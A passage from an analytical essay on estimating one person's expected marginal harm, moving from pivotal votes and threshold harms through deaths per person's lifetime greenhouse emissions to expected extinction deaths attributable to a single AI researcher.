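A single peak cannot lie on both sides of 50 percent. On the side without it, each result is at least as likely as the one before as we move towards the tie, which makes the tie at least as likely as any result on that side. There are about *n*/2 results there. Their total probability is at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning, because the side belongs either to the underdog or to the favourite. The tie must be at least as likely as the average of these results, so its probability is at least

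*p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*.

If a million people vote and the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 5 million. In an even race, it is at least 1 in a million.

Barnett independently found a very similar argument. He adds the assumption that a favourite who fails to win a majority has at least an even chance of coming within ten points of the opponent. American Senate races from 2010 to 2018 fit this assumption, since the losing favourite came that close in eleven of the twelve upsets. The assumption puts more of the probability near a tie, which makes the minimum chance of a decisive vote five times as high, or 1 in a million when the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning.

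The bound also works for elections in two stages, where voters choose a local representative and the representatives choose a government. Suppose the local underdog has a 25 percent chance of winning, and the national underdog has a 10 percent chance if the constituency ties. With 50,000 local voters, the chance that one vote decides the seat is at least 1 in 100,000. With 500 equal constituencies, the chance that the seat decides the government is at least 1 in 2,500. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least 1 in 250 million that one vote decides the government. The electorate has 25 million voters, so this lower bound is one tenth of 1 in 25 million.

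Barnett imagines a voter whose beliefs about the result have two peaks, because the voter has seen one poll at 55 percent and another at 45 and suspects that one is a fraud but cannot tell which. A tie might then be less likely than either landslide, and less likely than the bound allows. Ord replies that the method often still works if the voter applies it to each possibility separately. If candidate A has a 95 percent chance of winning under one hypothesis and candidate B has a 95 percent chance under the other, the underdog's chance is 5 percent either way, so the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 10*n*. This requires that an upset be possible under both hypotheses.

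A commenter on Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, which discusses Ord's proof, raised a more basic objection. He objected that people calculate "the" probability of being decisive as if it did not depend on anyone's information. He imagined an intelligence analyst who expects Florida to split evenly, then discovers the day before the election that a foreign government controls the voting machines. The analyst's probability of casting the deciding vote immediately drops to zero, and no theorem can show that this is a mistake.

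The analyst is right, but Ord's proof assumes that the votes determine the winner, which the analyst no longer believes. Gelman gave a more ordinary example in the same discussion. Some 15 to 20 million people vote for president in California, and the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's lower bound, which falls as the underdog's chance of winning falls. If the underdog had one chance in 10,000 of carrying the state, the lower bound with 20 million voters would be 1 in 100 billion.

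So the proof rules out certain combinations of beliefs, rather than establishing a fact about an election that holds for every observer. A voter with single-peaked expectations who gives the underdog a 10 percent chance can't also claim that the chance of a tie is a billionth of 1/*n*. Voters also can't pick any number they like. Barnett gives the example of a man who foolishly believes that he has a 50 percent chance of tipping the election on his own. That belief might make it rational for him to vote, but we can't infer from it whether voting is worthwhile on a realistic estimate.

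### Harms that begin at a threshold

An election is one case of an outcome that changes when a total reaches a threshold. Suppose 1,000 factories leak a chemical into a lake, and all 50,000 fish die if enough factories leak. Nobody knows the threshold, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Since all 1,000 are leaking, the fish will certainly die. One factory could save them by stopping only if the threshold is exactly 1,000, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected marginal effect of each factory is therefore 50,000/1,000, or 50 fish, which is the same as its average share of the deaths.

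Shelly Kagan applied this reasoning to buying meat. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but one in 25 does, and it causes 25 more chickens to be produced. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold since the last order should expect to cause 1/25 × 25 = 1 additional chicken to be produced. On this view, a shopper has as much reason to abstain as if each purchase killed one chicken, even though any given purchase probably makes no difference.

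Parfit's miners showed that dividing a total by the number of contributors can give the wrong answer for each of them. The division works for the factories because every possible threshold is equally likely. More generally, we can draw a curve of the expected harm against the number of contributors. The average share is the height of the curve divided by that number, while the marginal effect is the slope of the curve at the end. They are equal if the curve is a straight line from zero, and otherwise only by luck. Different knowledge about the lake changes the slope without changing the average:

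| The number of factories it takes | Chance that one of the 1,000 is pivotal | Expected marginal effect | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 fish | 50 fish |
| between 901 and 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 500 fish | 50 fish |
| between 1 and 500 | 0 | 0 fish | 50 fish |

### Slack, and what a shopper can know

Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains often resemble the bottom row. Shops and suppliers keep more stock than they expect to sell, throw some of it away, and ignore small changes in demand. He argues that this slack can make the expected effect of one purchase far smaller than the average effect, and that we often know enough about the slack to be sure that it does.

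A supermarket might order 1,100 chickens a week and discard whatever it doesn't sell. The manager orders 100 fewer only if weekly sales drop below 900, and 100 more only if they reach 1,100. Sales to everyone else follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 20. A single purchase changes the order only if the other customers buy exactly 899 or exactly 1,099 chickens. The chance of either is about 1.5 in 10 million. Multiplying that by 100 chickens gives an expected effect of about 0.000015 chickens per purchase, although the supermarket orders 1.1 chickens on average for every one it sells.

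Each customer could truthfully say this, so the marginal effects of all 1,000 customers add up to almost nothing, even though there would be no order without customers. The result is strange but consistent, because each customer's marginal effect is calculated assuming that the others keep buying.

Kagan's defenders can question whether slack persists. If the supermarket freezes its unsold chickens, each purchase leaves one fewer in the freezer and brings the next order slightly closer. Over a year the supermarket must buy as many chickens as it sells, apart from any change in the stock it holds, so the frozen stock delays the effect of a purchase without reducing it. This reply works for goods that keep, but not for fresh chickens that the supermarket throws away at the end of the week, unless the manager eventually notices how many are thrown away.

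Shoppers also seldom know whether a shop works as the example describes. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it does and a 10 percent chance that the shop orders closely in line with sales, in which case each purchase leads to one more chicken. The expected effect is then about 0.1 chickens, nearly all from the less likely possibility. This is thousands of times the 0.000015 that the customer would calculate by treating the slack as certain. Brennan made much the same mistake by treating a lead of one percentage point as certain.

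That still does not justify using the average as the estimate. A tenth of a chicken is only a tenth of what Kagan's argument gives, and someone who works in the poultry trade might be able to lower the estimate further. Not knowing where a threshold lies does not give someone reason to think every place equally likely. A shopper who knows that supermarkets waste a lot of fresh meat has some evidence that buying it there has less than the average effect, and Budolfson is right that this evidence counts.

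Ord's reasoning limits how far slack can lower the effect of one purchase. In the supermarket, the marginal effect is tiny only because the chance that sales fall below 900 is less than one in three million. Suppose instead that a customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of sales between 800 and 899, and that the distribution peaks above that range. Of those 100 totals, 899 must be at least as likely as any other, so its probability is at least one in 1,000. One purchase then has at least that chance of preventing a cut of 100 chickens, so its expected effect is at least a tenth of a chicken.

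## Deaths per person from lifetime greenhouse gas emissions

Climate change is the field where researchers have done the most to estimate how many deaths one person's small contribution causes. Nearly everyone causes some carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, but each person's share of the total is tiny. Estimates of the harm from an average American's lifetime emissions range from about six months of lost life to one or two deaths. Some divide a predicted death toll among emitters to get an average share, while others calculate the marginal effect of an extra tonne.

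### Dividing up a death toll

The philosopher John Nolt published an early estimate in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011). He expected climate change to cause the suffering or death of two billion people over the next thousand years, and put an average American's share at one two-billionth. As Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, explains, Nolt treated this as responsibility for the suffering or death of one person:

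2,000,000,000 × 1/2,000,000,000 = 1.

Both this calculation and the AI calculation multiply a tiny number by billions of people, but Nolt's one two-billionth is a share of a total, while the one in a million in the AI calculation is a probability. Kawall denies that a two-billionth of the harm to two billion people is equivalent to the whole harm to one person. Whether he is right depends partly on what would happen without the American's emissions. If there would be one fewer victim, the answer of one is correct, but we can't find that out by dividing the total.

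Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, proposes a "1,000-tonne rule": burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one premature death. He starts from the roughly 10 million deaths a year that he connects with poverty, and supposes that 2 °C of warming would double this number for a century, adding a billion deaths. Burning a trillion tonnes of carbon causes about 2 °C of warming, so there would be one extra death per 1,000 tonnes. The carbon figure is a scientific estimate, but Parncutt calls the death toll an educated guess and thinks the true toll is probably between 300 million and 3 billion.

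The rule applies to tonnes of carbon, and it is easy to misapply to tonnes of CO₂. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of CO₂ when it burns, because it combines with oxygen. An average American emits about 1,276 tonnes of CO₂ in a lifetime, which contain 348 tonnes of carbon, so the rule gives 0.35 deaths. Parncutt's likely range for the total death toll gives a range of about 0.1 to 1 death per person.

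His central figure is also a median, and the expected value should be higher. He assumes that his estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If it is three times too low, the true toll is two billion deaths higher, but if it is three times too high, the true toll is only about 700 million lower. The mean of his distribution is about 1.8 billion deaths, or somewhat less if we rule out totals larger than the world's population.

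Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, compared the rule with other estimates and found several consistent with it. This is weak support, because the rule is so imprecise. Joshua Pearce has said the true number probably lies within a hundredfold range, from 0.1 to 10 deaths per 1,000 tons.

### Estimating the effect of an extra tonne

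Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimates how many people die because of one more tonne of CO₂. He adds deaths from heat and cold to DICE, an economic model of climate change that the economist William Nordhaus created. For each year from 2020 to 2100, Bressler multiplies three numbers:

extra deaths = (degrees of warming from the tonne) × (rise in the death rate per degree) × (deaths expected anyway).

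He then adds up the years. If the world is on course to warm by 4.1 °C by 2100, the sum is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. The average American's lifetime emissions therefore cause

1,276 × 0.000226 = 0.29 deaths.

State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, warns against concluding that each living American will kill 0.29 people. That figure is for a lifetime's emissions all added in 2020.

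The expected harm from one person's emissions depends heavily on how much everyone else emits, because an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world. In Bressler's model, climate change causes about 100,000 deaths a year at 2 °C of warming but more than four million at 4 °C. If the world instead cuts emissions quickly enough to limit warming to 2.4 °C, the same 1,276 tonnes cause 0.14 deaths.

Bressler's 0.29 is close to the 0.35 from the 1,000-tonne rule largely by luck, so neither figure confirms the other. He projects nine million deaths by 2100 with 2.4 °C of warming, while Parncutt projects a billion from 2 °C, about a hundred times as many. Much of the difference arises because Bressler leaves out hunger, infectious disease, war, floods and every death after 2100.

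The philosopher John Broome measures the harm in years of life. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises his 2021 paper *How Much Harm Does Each of Us Do?*, which estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if the response is moderately strong. Broome (2023), in *The focus on emissions*, estimates that a tonne shortens lives by about four hours on average. The economist Tamma Carleton and her colleagues had calculated the years of life lost per tonne but published only their monetary value, so Broome worked backwards from that. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, which take about three months from other people's lives. At the same rate, an American's 1,276 tonnes take about seven months, close to Broome's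 earlier estimate of half a year.

Converting years of life into deaths requires a guess about how many years the average victim loses. Seven months of lost life is about 0.06 deaths if that number is ten, and about 0.02 if it is thirty.

| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Harm from an average American's lifetime emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt | share of a total | suffering and death over 1,000 years | 1 person |
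| Parncutt | total divided by tonnes of carbon | premature deaths over one or two centuries | 0.35 deaths |
| Bressler | extra tonne | heat and cold deaths, 2020–2100 | 0.29 deaths at 4.1 °C, 0.14 at 2.4 °C |
| Broome, 2021 | extra emissions | years of life lost | 6 to 7 years or half a year, depending on the world's response |
| Broome, 2023 | extra tonne | years of life lost | about 7 months |

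### How far the result moves

Bressler also gives low and high estimates of how strongly temperature affects death rates. Multiplying each by 1,276 tonnes gives these numbers of deaths:

| Warming by 2100 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 °C | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 2.4 °C | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The negative numbers mean that the emissions save lives, presumably because milder winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. So it is uncertain whether the emissions increase or reduce deaths from heat and cold combined. Bressler thinks including the causes of death he omits would probably raise the total number of deaths.

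The period over which deaths are counted affects the estimate about as much as the temperature does. On the 4.1 °C path, a million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050 but 40 between 2096 and 2100, out of 226 over the whole period. If deaths continued at the final rate for another fifty years, there would be 400 more, and the American's 0.29 deaths would become 0.8. Broome gives a reason to expect fewer. People already live everywhere from the tropics to the polar regions, and he argues that they die from departures from the temperature they are used to, so once warming stops they will gradually adapt and the new temperature will stop killing them.

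The effect of adaptation before 2100 is harder to estimate. In most of the studies Bressler found that account for adaptation, it is projected to prevent many deaths. He combined three studies, one of which ignores adaptation. Leaving that study out raises the American's figure from 0.29 to 0.35, although accounting for adaptation should lower it. That study covers mostly richer regions, which probably made its death toll too low, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

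A rough check suggests that Bressler's rate per tonne may be too high. Parncutt cites research estimating that a trillion tonnes of carbon causes 1 to 2 °C of warming. At the top of that range, a million tonnes of CO₂ warms the world by about 0.00000055 °C. A curve fitted to Bressler's figures implies that at 4 °C each further degree kills about three million more people a year. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 deaths a year, or eight in five years, compared with Bressler's 40. Part of the gap may come from the DICE climate module, which other researchers have criticised and Bressler used unchanged. If his rate is five times too high throughout, an American's lifetime emissions cause about 0.06 deaths by 2100.

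### Whether one person's emissions make a difference

Broome argues that each person's emissions do a tiny fraction of the total harm, but "this total is so huge that even a tiny fraction is big". He is replying to philosophers who deny that individual emissions do any harm. Their position resembles the AI engineer's excuse that the total harm is terrible but one engineer's part in it changes nothing.

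In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome adds that "only zeros add up to zero", so emissions that are harmful together can't each do zero expected harm. Bakshi (2023) quotes this line while criticising the paper in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*. Broome's argument does not hold in general, as the example of the wasteful supermarket showed. If we added the customers one at a time, some would have to make a difference, but the last one might not.

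Broome's better argument, in his 2016 reply to critics of his book *Climate Matters*, is that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity. There is physical reason to expect something like this, because CO₂ from every source mixes in the same atmosphere and warming rises roughly in line with the total. Nothing in this process rounds emissions the way a shop manager might round sales to the nearest hundred. On Bressler's curve, harm rises more than proportionally at high temperatures, so an extra tonne does more harm than an average one.

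### Unpredictable weather

Another doubt arises because the weather is chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance now can completely change it later. Broome imagines someone who goes for a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car for fun. Within a few decades, he says, the drive will cause typhoons to form at different times and places. Some people will die who would have lived, and others will be saved. The drive is about as likely to do good as harm.

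This makes it hard to claim that the drive certainly has no effect. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks what grounds anyone has for claiming that individuals don't cause climate harms. But the same point also seems to leave the driver with no reason to stay at home, since the good and bad effects might cancel out.

Broome answers that the good and bad effects don't quite cancel. Suppose the drive emits 20 kilograms of CO₂, which at Bressler's rate causes 0.0000045 expected deaths. Suppose also that the disturbed weather will kill either 1,000 more people or 1,000 fewer. These figures are consistent if the chance of 1,000 more deaths is about 50.0000002 percent. Nobody could detect such a small bias in a single history of the weather, or find out afterwards what the drive had done. But climate scientists can run simulations many times with different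 levels of emissions and compare the averages. The drive will almost certainly change who lives and who dies, but its expected harm depends only on the slightly higher chance of more deaths.

Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also require us to skip a breath whenever we can, since breathing out releases CO₂ and disturbs the air. The usual answer is that the carbon in our breath came from plants, which had recently taken it out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer because Broome cares only about expected harm. But the origin of the carbon affects the expected harm, because the carbon in food would mostly have returned to the air anyway, while fossil carbon would have stayed underground.

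He also argues that staying at home disturbs the weather, so by the same reasoning it does expected harm too. Staying at home does disturb the weather, but expected harm is a comparison between two options, and driving and staying at home can't each be worse than the other. We don't know whether either disturbance will make the weather better or worse. The only predictable difference is that driving adds more CO₂.

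### From tonnes to research

Someone who takes seriously the 0.29 deaths from a lifetime of emissions also has reason to worry about very small extinction risks. With eight billion people alive, a net increase in extinction risk of 1 in 28 billion causes the same number of expected deaths. This comparison doesn't establish whether any AI researcher adds that much risk, and the methods used for emissions are of limited help in finding out.

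Bressler can calculate one rate and multiply it by anyone's emissions because a tonne of CO₂ emitted in Lagos this year does the same harm as one emitted in Chicago. AI research has no comparable unit. Suppose that a laboratory with 1,000 staff raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is 80 million expected deaths, and that the staff's effects simply add up. The average is 80,000 deaths each. But if ten people account for nine tenths of the effect, they each cause 7.2 million expected deaths and everyone else causes about 8,000, so the average is wrong for every member of staff. Some of them may even be reducing the risk.

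Other people's behaviour also affects the two cases differently. More emissions by others make an extra tonne more harmful, because warming does more damage in a hotter world. Extinction can happen only once, so if the risks are independent, a researcher adds less to the total when other people's work is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher's work has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If everyone else's work already carries a 10 percent risk, the researcher raises the total by 0.9 in a million. If everyone else's carries a 90 percent risk, the increase is only 0.1 in a million, because humanity would probably die out anyway. But AI risks may not be independent. One researcher's discovery might be harmless until someone else builds a large enough computer, so further work by others would make it more dangerous. Data on temperature and deaths show how the harm of an extra tonne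 changes with other people's emissions, but the equivalent relationship for AI is a matter of judgment.

Climate deaths are also many separate events, and researchers can study some of them now. Bressler surveyed 100 studies of climate and mortality, and could draw on records of how many people die on hot and cold days. Even with this evidence, his estimates range from lives saved to almost one death per American. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI from which to calculate a rate. An estimate for one researcher would be more like the 1,000-tonne rule than Bressler's calculation, because someone would have to guess the total harm first. Its denominator would also be less reliable, since we can measure the carbon people burn but not the danger a research community produces.

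Replacement reduces the effect of both choices, but not equally. If a driver stays at home, nobody hires another driver to make the trip. The unsold fuel may lower the price a little, so other people burn more. If they burn 0.3 litres more for each litre saved, the driver's effect falls by 30 percent. A laboratory that loses a researcher will usually look for a replacement. The researcher's effect is then the difference between the two people's work, plus the effect of the delay in filling the post.

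An estimate for an AI researcher can still follow Bressler and compare the world with and without the contribution, given a stated assumption about what everyone else does. As with temperature paths, it should give a result for each of several assumptions, since the answer may change a great deal. Broome's reply about the weather also applies in part. The expected harm of a researcher's work isn't zero merely because its consequences can't be traced. But simulations show which way emissions move the average. Without something similar for AI research, a researcher can't tell from Broome's reply whether the work does expected harm or expected good.

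Climate change also carries a small chance of human extinction, which the estimates of deaths per tonne don't include. In his essay on small chances of disaster, Broome compares the tens of millions of deaths he expects from likely warming with a one-in-a-hundred chance of billions of deaths. The two are similar in expected deaths, so an estimate that ignores the catastrophe could miss about half of the total. Broome says economists do ignore it when they calculate the harm from a tonne of CO₂, because economics has no adequate way to value such a loss. To include it, they would also need to know how much one more tonne raises the chance of catastrophe, and they can't learn that from records of deaths on hot days.

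## One AI contributor's chance of being pivotal

AI development has no countable unit like votes or tonnes of carbon, so estimating one researcher's chance of being pivotal requires a model of how research leads to catastrophe. The available models are crude, and their estimates for the same person can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Dividing P(doom) by the number of contributors

The simplest model starts with someone's P(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and divides it by the number of people who contribute to AI. If P(doom) is 10 percent and there are 100,000 contributors, each person's share is

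0.10 / 100,000 = 0.000001.

This is Häggström's test value of one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone.

Estimates of P(doom) vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers were very worried. The median gives the typical researcher's opinion, but someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

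Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the same question, and their median answer was 10 percent. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but this is not independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

Individual figures are even further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, lists 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, gives 10 to 20 percent but says anyone who estimates such a probability is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025)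 describes LeCun's figure as effectively zero.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The least worried experts tended to know the least about the central ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may look the arguments up. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took the survey, so the percentages may not hold for the profession.

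Low estimates can also come from comparing AI with past events. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* considers, among other comparisons, how many large animals died out after humans arrived and how often threatening inventions have wiped out humanity. No invention has, but a short record without a disaster doesn't prove that the risk is zero. A standard statistical rule for such cases adds half a disaster to the count and one to the number of trials. The estimate for the next invention then depends on which past inventions count as threatening. Eighty without an extinction give 0.5/81, or about 0.6 percent, while seven give about 6 percent.

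Across all his comparisons, Freitas-Groff estimates a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent depending on how he combines them. He separately estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, averaging 16 to 26 percent. So a P(doom) that includes loss of control could be far higher than the chance of extinction, and only the chance of extinction should be multiplied by eight billion lives.

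Dividing any of these figures also requires a decision about who counts as a contributor. Ten thousand might cover the researchers at the leading companies, and a million might include chip designers, data-centre builders and investors. Both numbers are illustrative. If every case of doom is an extinction, the expected deaths per person are:

| P(doom) | 10,000 contributors | 1,000,000 contributors |
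|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 240 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 16.2% | 129,600 | 1,296 |
| 70% | 560,000 | 5,600 |

These are average shares, which can be the wrong number to use, as Parfit's miners example showed. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an online post by someone choosing a career, had the same problem in estimating the value of work meant to reduce risk. It assumed that, in the scenarios where safety research might matter, the whole research community had a 10 percent chance of averting disaster, and it divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. The post's author then added a correction based on how much worse a community half the size would do.

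The correction can be large. Say 500 people would achieve 70 percent of what 1,000 would, and the benefit of each extra person shrinks by a constant percentage. If 1,000 people have a 10 percent chance of success, they add an average of 100 in a million each, but the last person to join adds only about 38 in a million.

### How risk changes with the size of a workforce

A model that avoids this mistake has to describe how the total risk changes as the workforce grows. A published set of such models for careers in AI safety measures results in *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Their author calls them "extremely naive and simple" and assumes the risk from AI is above 20 percent.

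| Model | Inputs | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|---|
| diminishing returns | 350 people now; going from none to 100,000 would cut risk by 20 percentage points | 49 |
| linear | going from 350 people to 10,000 would cut risk by 10 points | 10 |
| skewed | 350 people are cutting risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of this | 286 on average |

In the model with diminishing returns, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so every doubling reduces the risk by the same amount, here about 1.2 percentage points. One more person among 350 therefore reduces it by about

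0.20 / (ln 100,000 × 350) ≈ 0.00005,

or roughly 50 microdooms. If the field had 3,500 people, the figure would be only 5. The same curve implies that the first 350 people have already achieved half of everything that 100,000 could, which is hard to believe.

The linear model divides 10 percentage points by the 9,650 people who would join. The skewed model also calculates an average share, dividing 10 points by 350, but it shows how individual researchers vary around that average. The median researcher averts 31 microdooms, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, less than the mean.

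All three results depend on assuming a high initial P(doom). If the risk is 5 percent, as the median researcher in the survey estimated, no amount of safety work can reduce it by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The same arithmetic can be reversed for work that adds risk, but only as an illustration. The figure of 1.2 percentage points per doubling of the workforce was a guess about safety research, and we can't infer from it how much danger other researchers add. If each doubling of the workforce that makes AI more capable did add 1.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and 10,000 people did this work, one more person would add about 1.7 in a million, or 14,000 expected deaths.

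The curve for danger may also have a different shape. A few dozen people without a large computer might add no risk. The risk could then rise steeply as a group becomes able to build a dangerous system, and flatten once several companies can. On the steep part, one person's marginal effect would exceed the average share. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* warned that returns to safety work could follow the same kind of curve, since a researcher a hundred times better than everyone else might have no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation of such people might solve it.

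A more basic difficulty is deciding what one extra person changes. If enough companies are trying to build dangerous AI, one of them will probably succeed eventually whether or not a given engineer helps. In that case, the engineer mainly affects when that happens.

### How much sooner dangerous AI arrives

Earlier arrival can be more dangerous because it leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems, test them and pass laws about them. One contributor's effect on the risk is the time they save multiplied by the risk added by each unit of time saved. Nobody has measured either quantity for an individual, so the inputs in the following example are illustrative.

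Suppose that delaying dangerous AI by a year would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that shorter delays would reduce it in proportion. A year has 8,766 hours, so bringing the date forward by one hour adds

0.01 / 8,766 ≈ 0.0000011,

or about 1.1 in a million.

Now suppose that 10,000 researchers work on AI and one more joins them for the last three years before dangerous AI arrives. The workforce grows by 0.01 percent, but progress speeds up by less than this because research also needs computers and data, which have not increased. Economists call the percentage increase in output from a one percent increase in some input its *output elasticity*. If the elasticity of research labour is 0.4, progress becomes 0.004 percent faster. Three years have 26,298 hours, so the extra researcher saves

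26,298 × 0.4 / 10,000 ≈ 1.05 hours.

This adds about 1.2 in a million to the risk, or 9,600 expected deaths. If the company would otherwise have hired someone who did 90 percent as much, the researcher is responsible for only a tenth of the speed-up, or about 960 expected deaths.

Saving an hour could decide whether humanity survives, although in almost every course of history it would make no difference. Suppose that the people testing a model will eventually find a fatal flaw in it, but nobody knows whether they will find it before or after the release. If the possible times are spread over several years, there is a small chance that saving an hour moves the discovery from just after the release to just before it. By the same reasoning, one vote has a small chance of breaking a tie in an election whose result nobody can forecast precisely. Release dates also act as thresholds, since an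 hour saved will occasionally allow a team to meet a deadline instead of waiting for weeks.

By the same calculation, a laboratory that brings dangerous AI forward by three months adds a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, or 20 million expected deaths. The three months must be relative to what would happen without the laboratory, including what its staff and investors would do elsewhere. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* considers the possibility that Anthropic's work doesn't bring powerful AI forward, because several other organisations are already racing towards it. If rivals would have built dangerous AI only nine days later without the laboratory, the expected deaths it adds would fall from 20 million to about two million.

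### Which inputs matter most

The researcher's calculation can be written as

expected deaths = *N* × *r* × *t* × *e* × *q* × (1 − *s*) / *W*,

where *N* is eight billion people, *r* the risk that a year's delay removes, *t* the number of years worked, *e* the elasticity and *W* the number of researchers. The contributor's productivity compared with the average researcher's is *q*, and *s* is the share of their work that a replacement would do. Since everything is multiplied, doubling *r* has the same effect as doubling *q*. An input matters more only if we know less about it. Changing one input at a time, and starting from 960 deaths, gives:

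| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk removed by a year's delay | 1 percentage point | 0.003 to 7 points | 3 to 6,700 |
| productivity compared with the average | 1 | 0.1 to 100 | 96 to 96,000 |
| share a replacement would do | 90% | 99% to none | 96 to 9,600 |
| number of researchers | 10,000 | 100,000 to 1,000 | 96 to 9,600 |
| years worked | 3 | 1 to 10 | 320 to 3,200 |
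| elasticity | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 240 to 1,900 |

The effect of delay has the widest range of any input, a factor of more than 2,000, and is the hardest for a contributor to find out. Its lower end uses the lowest of Freitas-Groff's averages, 0.03 percent, and assumes that a year's delay removes a tenth of it. P(doom) matters in this model too, because delay can't remove more risk than there is.

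The upper end comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which gives a 7 percent risk of AI takeover if countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety, and 75 percent if hardly anyone makes an effort. Dividing the 68-point difference by ten years gives almost 7 points a year. This is surely too high for delay alone, because the safer scenario also has far more political will and investment in safety. A year in which nobody does anything useful might not reduce the risk at all. The figures are also for takeover, which people might survive.

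Delay also has risks, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. *Differential technological development* describes a model in which bringing advanced AI forward by a year reduces the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.16 percentage points, presumably because there is less time for them to happen first. If the one point in the example counts only risk from AI, subtracting 0.16 leaves 0.84 points, and the 960 deaths fall to about 810. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to build a superintelligent system similarly depends on how fast people can make it safer and on the background risk of extinction. If safety improves slowly enough, the net benefit of delay can be zero or negative.

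The value of an hour probably also depends on when it is saved. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021, expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he also argues that slowing progress early leads to faster progress later, as people discover that they have underestimated what AI can do. If he is right, an hour saved several years before dangerous AI arrives takes away less safety work than an hour saved shortly before, and may not bring the arrival forward by a full hour.

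### Whether someone else would do the work

Replaceability can make the estimate very small, but only if the replacement would do nearly all of the same work. If a replacement would do half the work, the expected deaths fall from 9,600 to 4,800. If the replacement would do 99 percent of it, they fall to 96. An engineer who says "someone else would do it" may well be right, but that alone doesn't show that the engineer's joining makes no difference.

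Even an equally good replacement takes time to find. If the post would stay empty for six months out of the three years, the contributor is responsible for a sixth of the work. That share accounts for 1,600 expected deaths, more than in the example where a slightly worse replacement starts at once.

If a company replaces a contributor by hiring from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, which it may fill by hiring from a third company. This chain of hires ends when someone joins from outside the industry or a company leaves a post empty. If it ends with an empty post, the industry has one fewer researcher, even though the contributor seems easy to replace at the original company.

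Basic labour economics gives a rule for how often this happens. When a worker withdraws, wages rise slightly, which attracts some people into the industry and leads companies to employ fewer people. Let *S* be how strongly the supply of workers responds to wages and *D* how strongly companies' hiring does. Employment in the industry then falls by

*D* / (*S* + *D*)

of a worker. If supply and hiring respond equally, half of the lost work is replaced. Replacing 90 percent of it requires supply to respond nine times as strongly as hiring.

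When few people have the necessary skills and most of them already have jobs, supply may respond weakly to higher wages. If it responds a quarter as strongly as hiring does, the industry replaces only 20 percent of the leaver's contribution, and the example gives 7,680 expected deaths instead of 960. But *D* may be small too. If companies will pay almost anything to keep their posts filled, higher wages hardly reduce the number of jobs, and nearly every leaver gets a replacement. So a shortage of talent does not by itself show that one person is hard to replace. The newcomer at the end of the chain may also be less productive than the person who left, which increases the leaver's effect.

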